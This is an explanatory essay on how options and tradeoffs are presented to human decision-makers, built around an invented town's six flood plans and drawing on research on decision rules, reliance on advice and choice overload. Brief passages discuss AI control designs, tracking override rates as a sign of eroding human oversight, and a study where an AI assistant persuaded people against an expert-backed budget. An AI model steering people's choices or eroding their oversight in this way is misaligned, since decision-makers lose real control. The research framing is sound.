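# Presenting alternative options and tradeoffs to human decision-makers

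## Choosing among several plans: the setting and the basic terms

People who prepare a decision for someone else usually offer that person alternatives. For example, civil servants might send a minister three options, and a surgeon might describe two operations and the possibility of waiting. Psychologists and economists have long studied how presenting alternatives differently affects what people choose, and engineers have built software that searches for good designs and displays them. AI systems have made the subject more pressing because they can write plans for a problem faster than anyone can read them.

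The work has three stages. First, a proposer (a staff, an optimisation program or an AI system) produces plans, each of them a course of action with predicted results. A person or system then narrows the plans to a few and decides their order, their wording and whether to mark one as the favourite. Finally, the decision-maker, the person or group with authority over the matter, approves one plan, amends one or rejects them all. The decision-maker normally sees only the plans kept in the second stage. If an engineer draws up forty flood plans and shows a town council three, the engineer has already made a large part of the decision, even if the council votes freely.

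### The open agency model

Some of the recent interest in this arrangement comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, a proposal for using very capable AI safely. Drexler divides planning and action into separate roles, though one large model could fill several of them. Much earlier writing on AI risk had imagined a single agent that forms a plan internally, perhaps in a form no human can read, and then carries it out. In Drexler's proposal, people give a goal as a prompt to several different generative models, which are systems that produce text or designs on request. The models return many different plans, most of which nobody will use. Separate systems compare and criticise the plans. Others carry out the selected plan in small steps, on a schedule and a budget, while still others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Because planning and acting are separate roles,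 the plan has to exist as a readable description, and Drexler regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that humans choose, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and clarify tradeoffs. Its precedent is the ordinary large institution, where planning teams generate alternatives and someone else chooses among them.

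A related design, from a researcher who writes as davidad, gives people a narrower choice, between one plan and the status quo. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes a program that calculates what each stakeholder would gain from each possible policy. The program then selects one compromise, such that no other policy would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. The stakeholders read reports on that policy and on what would happen without it, then use some voting rule to decide whether to go ahead. In 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated, but it remains a clear example of a process in which software narrows the options almost entirely on its own.

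One reader who replied to Drexler doubted that generating many proposals and picking one adds much. Picking one of N equally likely options conveys only log₂ N bits of information about what the chooser wants, while a proposal for an advanced task runs to at least kilobytes, and somebody must spend time reading it. Even with an unrealistically high limit of four billion proposals, the choice gives only 32 bits, or four bytes. (A choice among six plans gives about 2.6 bits.) The commenter would rather spend the effort on feedback, by showing two proposals, asking which is better, writing two more based on the answer, and repeating, so that four billion proposals seen in pairs would yield two billion bits.

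The arithmetic is right, but it counts only the final choice, and the decision-maker also expresses wishes earlier, in the request. A town that asks for flood protection for 1,000 named homes at a cost of up to £60m has ruled out almost every possible document before reading any. A single bit can also matter a great deal, for instance if it stops a plan that would flood the next village. Drexler's model already includes revising plans, so it can accommodate repeated feedback. But part of the objection still holds. Someone who picks one plan out of six can express very little of what they want through that choice, so a great deal depends on which six they see.

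### Six flood plans

The example throughout is an invented town with 1,000 homes at risk of flooding. Its council is considering six plans.

| Plan | Cost (£m) | Homes protected | Years to build | Wetland lost (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 300 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 35 | 600 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 800 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 60 | 950 | 6 | 30 |
| E | 40 | 550 | 4 | 12 |
| F | 45 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

Each plan is an *option* the council can choose. The *menu* is the set of options the council sees at one time, so an engineer who presented only A, B and D would be offering a different menu. Each column after the first is an *objective*, which the council uses to compare the plans (psychologists usually say "attribute"). The council wants the number of homes to be high and the other three figures to be low. A *tradeoff* exists when doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. For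 example, moving from A to B protects 300 more homes but costs £15m more.

An option is *dominated* if some other option matches or beats it on every objective and beats it on at least one. Plan E is dominated by Plan B, which costs £5m less, protects 50 more homes, takes a year less to build and destroys two fewer hectares of wetland. No other plan dominates E, because A protects fewer homes and C, D and F cost more.

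No plan dominates any of the remaining five. A is the cheapest, D protects the most homes, and F is the only one that spares all of the wetland. Only A costs less than B, but A protects half as many homes. Only D protects more homes than C, but D costs £10m more. The *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of the undominated plans' results, which here is five rows of four numbers. Because the front contains results rather than plans, two different plans with the same four numbers would be a single point on it.

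The *default* is the option that takes effect if the decision-maker does nothing. For the town, this is presumably keeping its existing flood defences, a seventh option that the table leaves out. The council could change the default without changing any of the plans, for example by resolving that B goes ahead unless a member objects before the end of the month.

The council can drop E without deciding what matters most, provided the table is accurate and lists everything the council cares about. If E's route avoided a cemetery that B's would cut through, B would no longer dominate E.

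Among the other five, the table cannot settle the matter until someone says how much each objective counts. Suppose the council treats each protected home as worth £60,000 and ignores both wetland and delay. Plan B then brings £36m of protection for £35m, and every other plan costs more than it is worth. At £80,000 a home, D comes first with a surplus of £16m, against £14m for C and £13m for B. Now charge £200,000 for each hectare of lost wetland. D's surplus drops to £10m and C leads with £12.4m. A council with only £30m to spend can afford A and nothing else, while one that refuses to lose any wetland has to take F. (Putting prices on things is a *compensatory rule*, under which a strength can make up for a weakness; a fixed limit is an *elimination rule*.)

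So each of the five plans is the right choice for some reasonable council. An engineer or an AI system that calls one plan "best" has used a set of weights that the council may not share.

### What studies measure

The lack of a correct answer also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether one way of presenting options is better than another. *Decision quality* means how good the chosen option is by a stated standard. In a prediction task, the standard is what actually happens. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AI systems, and the researchers could count correct answers. With flood plans, a researcher might ask council members for their weights beforehand and check whether they chose the plan those weights favour. Researchers could also count how often people choose a dominated plan such as E,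 which is a mistake whatever the weights, but a council can pass that test and still choose badly among the other five plans.

Several other measures describe the choosers and the process:

- *Deferral* means choosing nothing for now, or keeping the status quo, when options are on offer. It need not be a failure: a council that expects better flood maps in the spring may be right to wait.
- *Satisfaction* is how pleased people are with their choice or with the way they made it.
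- *Confidence* is how sure they are that the choice is right. *More Isn't Always Better* had participants rate it from 0 to 6 both before and after the advice, so that the difference shows what the advice did to it.
- *Time* is how long the decision took.

A decision can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. A council could approve plan E in ten minutes and feel certain and pleased, even if another plan were better. The claim that one display "works better" than another therefore means little unless we know which measure improved.

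*Reliance* on advice is how far people follow it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind. People short of time, for example, sometimes follow advice they only half trust. Overreliance usually means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect where there is no clear standard of correctness, as with life choices and ethical judgements. Approving a flood plan is partly a decision of that kind, because even if it is true that B protects 600 homes, someone must still judge whether that is worth ten hectares of wetland.

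The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It overstates the AI's influence because it also counts people who already agreed, such as a councillor who wanted B before the system recommended it. The switch fraction avoids this by including only people who initially disagreed with the AI. It is the share of them who switched to the AI's answer.

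In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked with an AI assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating the risks, and then decided again. The researchers counted a switch to rejection as following the assistant. This measure needs no correct answer, so it suits a choice between plans. But people must decide before they see the advice, which councils seldom do, and the count doesn't show whether a change of mind was wise. To judge that, *More Isn't Always Better* also scored accuracy in cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed, which again required correct answers.

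Outside the laboratory, logs from AI tools may record little beyond approvals and rejections, so measurement has to rely on cruder figures. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. The trend matters because thousands of individually sensible delegations could add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. By itself, a low override rate could mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is reading it. The second explanation becomes more likely if the time people have for each decision is also shrinking.

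### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degree. A person gives an initial estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travelled:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, credits the measure to Harvey and Fischer. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give an example: someone starts at 150, is advised 163 and settles on 155, which gives a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved away from it, possibly out of distrust.

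*Stuck on Suggestions* gives 0.5 as the generally rational weight for advice that is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. A councillor who gets a figure from a flood engineer should presumably give it more weight than that. But Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents tended to weight their own opinion above the adviser's, and Himmelstein and Budescu put the common average weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3.

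An average weight can mislead because people use advice in different ways. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, a person declines the advice, adopts it fully or compromises. An average of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way, or from seven who ignored the advice and three who adopted it fully. The formula can also give extreme weights when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 49, hears 50 and ends at 52 gets a weight of 3, and if the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

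With two advisers, each gets a weight of its own. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a final forecast as a weighted average of the person's initial estimate, advice from a company's AI and advice from the person's own AI, with weights that sum to one. In one experiment the researchers set the company's figure to offset the personal AI's error exactly, so that the plain average of the two recommendations was always correct. The 69 participants still missed by 24.9 on average, against 30.3 when the company's figure was left alone, and the gap was too imprecise to establish an improvement. The model shows how this can happen. Writing y for the true value, the error in the final forecast is

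w₀ × (initial estimate − y) + (w_P − w_E) × (personal AI's figure − y)

where w₀, w_P and w_E are the weights on the initial estimate, the personal AI and the company's AI. People carry over part of their own first error, and unless they weight the two advisers equally the advisers' errors do not cancel.

A choice between plans has no such scale, since nothing lies halfway between B and C. Weight of advice can still describe the numbers used to make the choice. Say the town's treasurer thinks £30m is the right budget, an AI system recommends £50m, and the treasurer settles on £35m. The weight of advice is 0.25. If the council then buys the most protection it can afford, it moves from plan A to plan B. The AI system's budget would have bought plan C, so by the switch fraction the council has not followed the advice at all.

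## How people compare options: weighing and eliminating

A council can choose among the five undominated flood plans by weighing (a compensatory rule) or by eliminating. The same person often uses both methods, sometimes within a single decision. Two councils with the same wishes and the same table can end up with different plans if they use different methods.

### Weighing

*Weighted adding* uses every figure in the table. The council gives each objective a weight. For each plan, it multiplies each score by the matching weight and adds the results. The council then chooses the plan with the highest total.

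Pounds and hectares can't be added together, so the figures must first be converted to a common scale. A simple way is to give the best of the five plans a 1 on each measure and the worst a 0. Costs run from £20m to £60m, for example, so plan B at £35m scores (60 − 35) / (60 − 20), or 0.63. The last two columns show the totals with equal weights (0.25 each) and with weights of 0.6 on homes, 0.2 on cost and 0.1 each on years and wetland.

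| Plan | Cost | Homes | Years | Wetland | Total, equal weights | Total, mostly homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | **0.71** | 0.38 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | **0.61** |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

With equal weights, the highest score goes to A, which protects the fewest homes. With the other weights, C scores highest by a small margin, and moving another 0.05 of weight from cost to homes would put D first.

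A weight is meaningful only in relation to the range it covers. With equal weights, going from the worst figure to the best counts the same on every objective, so protecting 650 more homes is worth the same as saving £40m, or about £62,000 a home. Likewise, a hectare of wetland is worth £1.3m and avoiding a year's delay is worth £10m. A council might well reject those prices if it saw them written down. The homes-heavy weights imply about £185,000 a home.

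Equal weighting is still a popular shortcut because it spares people from deciding what matters most. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) note in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* that some researchers have recommended it as a highly accurate simplification in certain settings.

### Rules that leave things out

*Satisficing*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. The chooser sets a cutoff on each objective and looks at one option at a time. Suppose the council wants at least 500 homes protected for at most £50m, within five years, with no more than ten hectares of wetland lost. Reading down the table, it rejects A for protecting too few homes, finds that B meets every cutoff, and stops without looking at C. If it had read from the bottom up, it would have stopped at F.

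In *lexicographic choice*, people pick the option that is best on their most important objective and use the next objective only to break ties. A council that puts homes first picks D, even though D is the worst plan on everything else. A less strict version treats small differences as ties. If the council considers a gap of up to 150 homes too small to matter, C ties with D on homes, and the council picks C because it costs less.

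Another rule is to compare options in pairs and keep whichever is better on more objectives. In the version that Payne and colleagues used, a tie goes to the option that is better on the last objective. If the council reads down the table, A beats B, C and D by three objectives to one, then ties with F and loses because F is better on wetland, the last objective. If the council reads up, F beats D and C but loses to B, which loses to A. The winner depends on where the council starts because the rule ranks A above B, B above F, and F above A.

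### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) describes the best-known elimination rule. The chooser picks an objective, drops every option that fails a cutoff on it, and repeats this with other objectives until one option remains. In Tversky's theory, the order of objectives is partly random, with important ones more likely to come up early. Later researchers often simplify the rule by going strictly from the most important objective to the least.

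Say the council's cutoffs are:

- a cost of at most £40m
- at most ten hectares of wetland lost
- at least 700 homes protected
- at most two years to build

No plan meets all four criteria, so the result depends on the order in which the council applies them. If it starts with homes, only C and D remain. If it then applies the wetland criterion, it eliminates D and is left with C. It never applies its cost limit, which C would have failed.

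If the council starts with cost, only A and B remain. Both meet the wetland cutoff. Neither protects 700 homes, so the council skips that cutoff because it would eliminate both. The two-year limit then eliminates B, leaving A, which protects 300 homes. With the same four cutoffs in the earlier order, the council chose an option that protects 800.

### What people look at before they choose

Researchers cannot see which rule a person is using, so they infer it from the information the person looks at. The classic tool is an information board, a grid of options and attributes with the figures hidden. The person uncovers one figure at a time while the researcher records the order. Mouselab, a computer version from the 1980s, shows each figure only while the cursor is over its box.

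One clue is how evenly people search. Weighted adding needs the same figures for every option, while someone who is eliminating stops looking at an option once it has failed. Another clue is direction. A person who reads all of plan B's figures and then all of plan C's is searching by option, as weighted adding and satisficing suggest. A person who checks the number of homes for every plan before looking at any costs is searching by attribute, as elimination by aspects suggests. Payne and colleagues summarise direction in an index:

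(moves within an option − moves within an attribute) / (moves within an option + moves within an attribute)

It runs from −1, for search entirely by attribute, to +1, for search entirely by option.

Studies support the idea that people rely more on elimination as the number of options grows. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982) reviews several of them. In a 1976 information-board study, people tended to weigh strengths against weaknesses when they had two options and to eliminate options when they had more. This shift appeared in 17 of the 18 participants, but in only 14 of 25 in a 1978 study with gambles. In *The impact of task complexity on information use in multi‐attribute decision making* (Timmermans, 1993), 48 people selected the best candidate for a job. As the number of candidates rose, they considered fewer attributes and relied more on elimination. They most often compared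 a candidate with a fixed standard, and did so more at the beginning than towards the end, which would fit people first screening out weak candidates and then looking harder at the rest.

There is weaker evidence that adding attributes changes the rule people use to choose. Payne's 1976 study found no sign of such a change. Another study in the review found that people became more selective about which attributes they looked at but kept the same rule. A council given a longer table of objectives may therefore skip some columns but be no quicker to reject plans.

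*Process tracing methods* (Ford, Schmitt and colleagues, 1989) reviewed process-tracing research and found that people usually combine information in ways that a weighted sum does not describe, according to Kerstholt (1990) in *Do information search patterns reflect integration rules?* Yet statistical models built on weighted sums predict people's choices well, and Kerstholt set out to explain this conflict.

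Kerstholt asked 21 young men to rate the features of rented apartments and rank eight attributes by importance, which gave each man his own weighted score for every apartment. The men then chose from three or six apartments, described by four or eight attributes, on a computerised information board. They uncovered 75% of the figures in the smallest problem and 47% in the largest, but their choices did not fit their weighted scores any less well in the largest. On a scale where 1 is a man's best apartment by his own weights and 0 his worst, their choices averaged 0.75 in the smallest problem and 0.83 in the largest. Uncovering a smaller share of the figures is usually taken as a sign that people are moving away from weighing, which should have made the fit worse.

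Each of those averages comes from only 21 choices, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change. But it does show that search records, while good evidence of what people looked at, are weaker evidence of how they combined that information. As Kerstholt suggests, someone can guess a figure without uncovering it. A councillor who sees that a plan costs £20m might assume that it protects few homes, and weigh that guess along with everything else. People can also eliminate options and still choose one near the top of their own weighted ranking.

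Eye-tracking makes it easier to follow what people look at when they can see the whole table at once. Meißner, Oppewal and Huber (2020), in *Surprising adaptivity to set size changes in multi-attribute repeated choice tasks*, tracked eye movements across eight choices to test how quickly people adjust when the number of options changes. As the title indicates, people were more adaptable than some recent research had implied by describing them as "sticky adapters" who carry old search habits into new decisions. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, which studied bank loan officers, notes that most of the early research concerned consumer purchases, so applying it to a council or a minister takes some extrapolation.

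### Counting mental steps

Payne, Bettman and Johnson argue that people change rules because the effort a rule takes and the accuracy it gives both depend on the problem. To measure effort, they break each rule into elementary steps such as reading a figure, comparing two figures, adding, multiplying and dropping an option.

Once the scores and weights in the flood table are worked out, weighted adding takes 79 steps: 40 readings (a score and a weight for each of 20 cells), 20 multiplications, 15 additions and 4 comparisons. Eliminating options on homes and then on wetland takes 33 steps, including those needed to find the most important objective each time.

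In *Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1986) tested whether such counts predict real effort. They trained seven adults to apply six rules to choices among job candidates. Mouselab only let people open boxes in sequence, so the researchers knew which steps each person was supposed to take. A model that gave each kind of step its own duration, and allowed for practice and differences between people, explained 81% of the variation in decision times. Reading a figure took about 1.2 seconds, an addition about 0.8 and a multiplication about 2.2. At those speeds, weighted adding would take a councillor about 105 seconds and the elimination about 29.

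Elimination accounted for 32% of the trials with errors, compared with 27% for weighted adding, perhaps because people have to remember what they have already ruled out.

For accuracy, Payne and colleagues turned to simulation. They applied ten rules to random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes, using 200 problems in each of 288 conditions. They scored a rule's choice by how much better it was than a random pick:

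accuracy = (value of choice − value of random pick) / (value of best option − value of random pick)

Value means the weighted total, so weighted adding scores 1 by definition. The results in the table are for decisions made without a time limit. "Similar" and "unequal" describe the weights, and the last two columns come from problems with no dominated options.

| Rule | Average steps | All options, similar | All options, unequal | Undominated only, similar | Undominated only, unequal |
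|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Elimination by aspects | 82–88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Eliminate to three, then weigh | 102–106 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Satisficing | 49–61 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

No shortcut works well in every situation. When one attribute matters far more than the others, looking only at that attribute gets 90% of the available benefit for under half the effort. When the attributes matter about equally and the set includes dominated options, weighting every attribute equally gets 89%.

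Most of the shortcuts perform worse when the dominated options are removed, and satisficing becomes little better than picking at random. A mixed set contains some options that are poor all round, which even a crude rule can avoid. Among undominated options, being good at one thing usually means being bad at another, so the choice depends on the weights that a crude rule ignores. An engineer who removes plan E before the meeting spares the council a mistake, but shortcuts will work less well for choosing among the remaining plans.

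Time limits change the ranking. When Payne and colleagues allowed only 50 steps, weighted adding fell to between 0.12 and 0.28, because it often ran out of time before reaching some of the options. Elimination by aspects still scored between 0.48 and 0.65, because it covers every option early.

They then tested whether people adapt in the same way. Sixteen students each made 40 choices among four gambles with real payoffs of up to $9.99, and half of the choices had a 15-second limit. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the search index moved from −0.12 to −0.37, towards search by attribute. This shift matches the simulation results, and a wish to save effort cannot easily explain it, because the rules take about the same number of steps either way. The time limit moved the index only from −0.22 to −0.28. Under the limit, accuracy rose from 0.33 in the first half of the session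 to 0.63 in the second, which was about the same as without a limit, so the students seem to have needed practice.

The evidence that hurried people change decision rules is weak. In a follow-up experiment with a 25-second limit, the index hardly changed. *The impact of time constraint on information search strategies*, which used a six-by-six board, also found no change in search pattern. People under a time limit screened on fewer attributes and kept fewer options for the final choice.

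### Resource-rational models

Later *resource-rational* models ask which way of choosing would be best for someone whose thinking has a cost. In the simplest version, the person uses the rule with the highest

expected value of the option chosen − (cost per step × number of steps)

Suppose we subtract 0.002 from a strategy's accuracy in the simulation for each step it takes. When no option is dominated and the weights are unequal, lexicographic choice scores 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 and weighted adding scores 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, so the shortcut is better. When the weights are similar, lexicographic choice scores only 0.55, and weighted adding is better. A person who always puts the same value on effort would therefore weigh the options in some decisions and take a shortcut in others. In more detailed models, the person makes the same comparison before each look at the table and uncovers another figure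 only if what it might reveal is worth the effort.

Working out the best rule also takes effort, so someone who did so before every decision would save nothing. People may instead learn from experience which rules work well in which situations, as the students apparently did. Payne's review describes a related proposal in which features of the problem trigger a rule without any conscious choice. Researchers using these models also need an independent measure of how much effort thinking takes. If they can set it freely for each person and task, they can make almost any behaviour look sensible.

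Some behaviour is hard to explain as an attempt to save effort. Payne's review describes experiments in which people chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet offered more money for the second. Larger incentives should have made careful thought more worthwhile, but they did not reduce these reversals. The economists Grether and Plott took this as evidence against the cost-benefit account. That account may explain much about when people simplify without explaining every inconsistency.

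### When elimination loses the best plan

Eliminating options can lead to a good or a bad choice, depending on which objective comes first. The flood plans illustrate this on Payne and colleagues' accuracy scale, where the best option scores 1 and a random choice scores 0 on average. For the council that puts 0.6 of its weight on homes, the five plans average 0.504 and C is best at 0.610. If the council eliminates plans from its most important objective down, it chooses C, for an accuracy of 1. If it picks the plan that protects the most homes, it chooses D, for 0.91. If it starts eliminating with cost, it chooses A, the worst of the five by its own weights, for −1.15.

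But the council would also choose A if it weighted every criterion equally. The problem is that it based its choice on a criterion it cares less about, which can happen whether it adds up scores or eliminates options.

A cutoff does no harm if it is a real limit. If the town cannot legally borrow more than £40m, for example, C was never available. But if £40m is just an arbitrary round number, the council has rejected its best plan over a £10m difference that it might have been willing to pay. Small changes to a cutoff can also matter a great deal. Raising the minimum from 700 homes to 850 would remove C and leave only D.

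Payne points out that elimination also leaves no second choice. If a landowner blocks plan C, a council that weighed the plans can turn to plan D, which scored 0.60. A council that used elimination knows only where each rejected plan failed, and may have to start again.

Shortcuts are also often criticized as inconsistent. Someone who prefers plan A to B, B to F and F to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up back at the first plan with less money, which economists call a money pump. Elimination need not lead to this. *A Theory of Choice by Elimination* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2007) describes a formal rule that picks the option no comparable option can eliminate, and this rule is immune to money-pump arguments. In that model, options eliminate each other instead of failing fixed cutoffs, so the result does not show that every rule described here is immune.

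Using elimination only to shorten the list avoids much of the loss in accuracy. In the simulations, eliminating until three or fewer options remained and then weighing them was more accurate than elimination alone whenever there was no time limit. If the council that cares most about homes uses this method and eliminates on homes first, it chooses C. If it eliminates on cost first, it then weighs the two remaining options and chooses B, which protects twice as many homes as A.

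## When more options help and when they hurt

Adding a seventh flood plan cannot make the best available plan any worse, but it can leave the council worse off, because every plan takes time to study and people may judge less well when they have more to compare. *Choice overload* occurs when adding options causes a worse outcome, which might be no choice at all, a poorer choice, or less satisfaction with the choice.

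### A simple model of menu size

Suppose the values of plans follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the council inspects several at random and picks the one it rates highest. The second column below shows how far the best of these plans should exceed an average plan, in standard deviations (a measure of spread). The last two columns show the council's gain after subtracting 0.1 standard deviations for each plan it inspects beyond the first.

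| Plans | Expected value of the best | Gain from the last plan | Net value, perfect judge | Net value, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.65 | **0.22** |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.10 | **0.77** | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

A perfect judge should stop at six plans, because the sixth adds slightly more than 0.1 and the seventh adds less. The imperfect judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the plans' true values, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, so picking the top-rated plan brings only half the benefit shown in the second column. A fourth plan adds 0.09, less than the 0.1 needed to justify it, so this judge should stop at three.

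*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) cites a 1990 model by Hauser and Wernerfelt in which shoppers weigh the effort of searching against what they expect to find.

The numbers six and three depend on several assumptions:

- *The plans are independent of one another.* If the values of any two plans had a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because one engineer drew them all up, the differences between plans would be half as large. Even a perfect judge should then stop at three.
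- *Accuracy stays the same as the menu grows.* Someone who judges three plans perfectly, but manages a correlation of only 0.5 when rushing through ten, can expect 0.85 from the three and 0.77 from the ten, before paying for any inspection.
- *The council fixes the number in advance.* A perfect judge who can look at one plan at a time should instead take the first that is at least 0.9 standard deviations above average. That is satisficing with a well-chosen cutoff.
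- *The council must choose something.* The model leaves out the option of keeping the existing defences.

The cost of 0.1 standard deviations per plan is also just an example, and it is probably far too high for a large project. If each protected home is worth £80,000, the six flood plans' surpluses have a standard deviation of about £8m, so inspecting one plan would cost £800,000. If a proper review instead costs £80,000, the perfect judge should review about 40 plans and the imperfect judge 22. With this much money at stake, the cost of review is a weak argument for a short menu. A better argument would be that people choose worse, or don't choose at all, when the menu is long, but only experiments can show whether they do.

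### Jam and chocolate

The best-known experiment took place in an upmarket grocery shop. Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When choice is demotivating*, set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who approached it a $1 coupon towards a jar. Of the people who stopped at the small display, 30% bought jam, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one.

According to Sivers's *Customers given too many choices are 10x less likely to buy*, 60% of customers stopped at the display of 24 jams and 40% at the display of six. The extra visitors to the larger display may have been less interested in buying, which would exaggerate the effect. But of everyone who walked past, about 12% bought jam when there were six and 1.8% when there were 24, still a ratio of nearly seven to one. Both groups tasted 1.5 jams on average, so people at the larger display did not buy less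 because they had eaten more.

In a second experiment, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. Only 12% of the group with 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of the other group. Iyengar and Lepper also offered students extra credit for writing an essay. Of the students given 6 possible topics, 74% wrote one, compared with 60% of those given 30.

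Attempts to reproduce the results of the first two experiments failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people and found almost no difference. Greifeneder found none with chocolates in a laboratory, and a version with jelly beans also failed to show the effect. The new studies differed from the originals in country and in small details of procedure. If such details can remove the effect, we can't expect it to appear reliably in council decisions.

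### Combining the studies

Scheibehenne and colleagues then pooled the results of 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, in a meta-analysis. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. For each condition, they expressed the difference between the two menus in standard deviations, with a positive number indicating overload. The mean was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

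An average effect near zero could mean that menu size rarely matters, or that larger menus help in some conditions and hurt in others. The results varied more than chance would explain, but much of the extra variation disappeared when the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest results. Published studies found more overload than unpublished ones.

People who knew the subject or already knew what they wanted did better with more options. In one of the pooled experiments, by Chernev, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The effect was 0.72 for people who had not formed an idea of their ideal chocolate and −0.36 for people who had, where a positive value means that more options hurt.

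Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people and looked for the conditions that matter. They found that four factors make overload more likely:

- a more difficult task, for example one with a time limit
- a more complex set of options, for example one without a clear winner
- uncertainty about one's own preferences
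- a stronger wish to keep effort low.

Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect of a larger menu was significant, contrary to the earlier result.

Both meta-analyses can be right because one estimates the average effect and the other estimates the effect under particular conditions. If half of all experiments used expert choosers and found an effect of −0.4, while the other half used novices and found +0.4, the mean would be zero even though novices suffered from overload. Researchers often design these experiments to show the effect reversing, so the overall mean partly reflects which conditions they chose to study and is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular council. But an effect that appears only after adjusting for conditions is reliable only if researchers have identified the right conditions and the published studies are a fair sample. Simonsohn, Nelson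 and Simmons (2014), in *p-Curve and Effect Size*, developed a correction for journals' preference for significant results and applied it to this literature. Later researchers count their analysis among those that found little support for overload.

### A peak that moves

Zhang and Xu (2021) offer a more specific explanation in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*. They suppose that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak varies by person and task. If novices are most satisfied with 8 options and experts with 16, an experiment comparing 8 options with 16 will find overload among novices and the opposite among experts. An experiment comparing 2 options with 6 will find that both groups are more satisfied with 6.

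Experiments should therefore disagree most when their menu sizes lie near the peaks. Zhang and Xu tested this on most of the data from the 2015 meta-analysis. They sorted the experiments by the average of their two menu sizes and measured how widely the effects varied among experiments with similar averages. The standard deviation was 0.25 when the sizes averaged about 5, rose to 1.74 at 12, and fell to 0.48 at 19. Their main measure of disagreement, which adjusts for the gap between the two menu sizes, was highest at averages of 10 to 12.

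Zhang and Xu take this pattern of disagreement as strong evidence that overload exists. But their proof covers only certain families of curves, and a different curve can produce the same pattern without any overload. Suppose satisfaction rises by one point per option until it levels off, at 8 options for some people and 16 for others. Going from 2 options to 6 adds four points for everyone, and going from 18 to 22 adds none. Going from 10 to 14 adds four points for the second group only, so results vary most in the middle. Levelling off can't explain the experiments in which people did worse with more options, but the pattern is weaker evidence of overload than Zhang and Xu suggest. It also doesn't show that 10 or 12 options is the right size for a menu, since their main finding is that the peak moves.

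Ordinary experiments may also miss some overload. One common test detects overload only if more people choose nothing from the large menu than from the small one. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, show how demanding this is. If 12% of people buy from a set of six jams, and liking one jam is independent of liking another, about 40% should find something to buy among 24. Overload could keep purchases well below 40%, and the test would miss it unless they fell below 12%. Tastes in jam are surely not independent, so 40% is too high, but the test can still miss overload.

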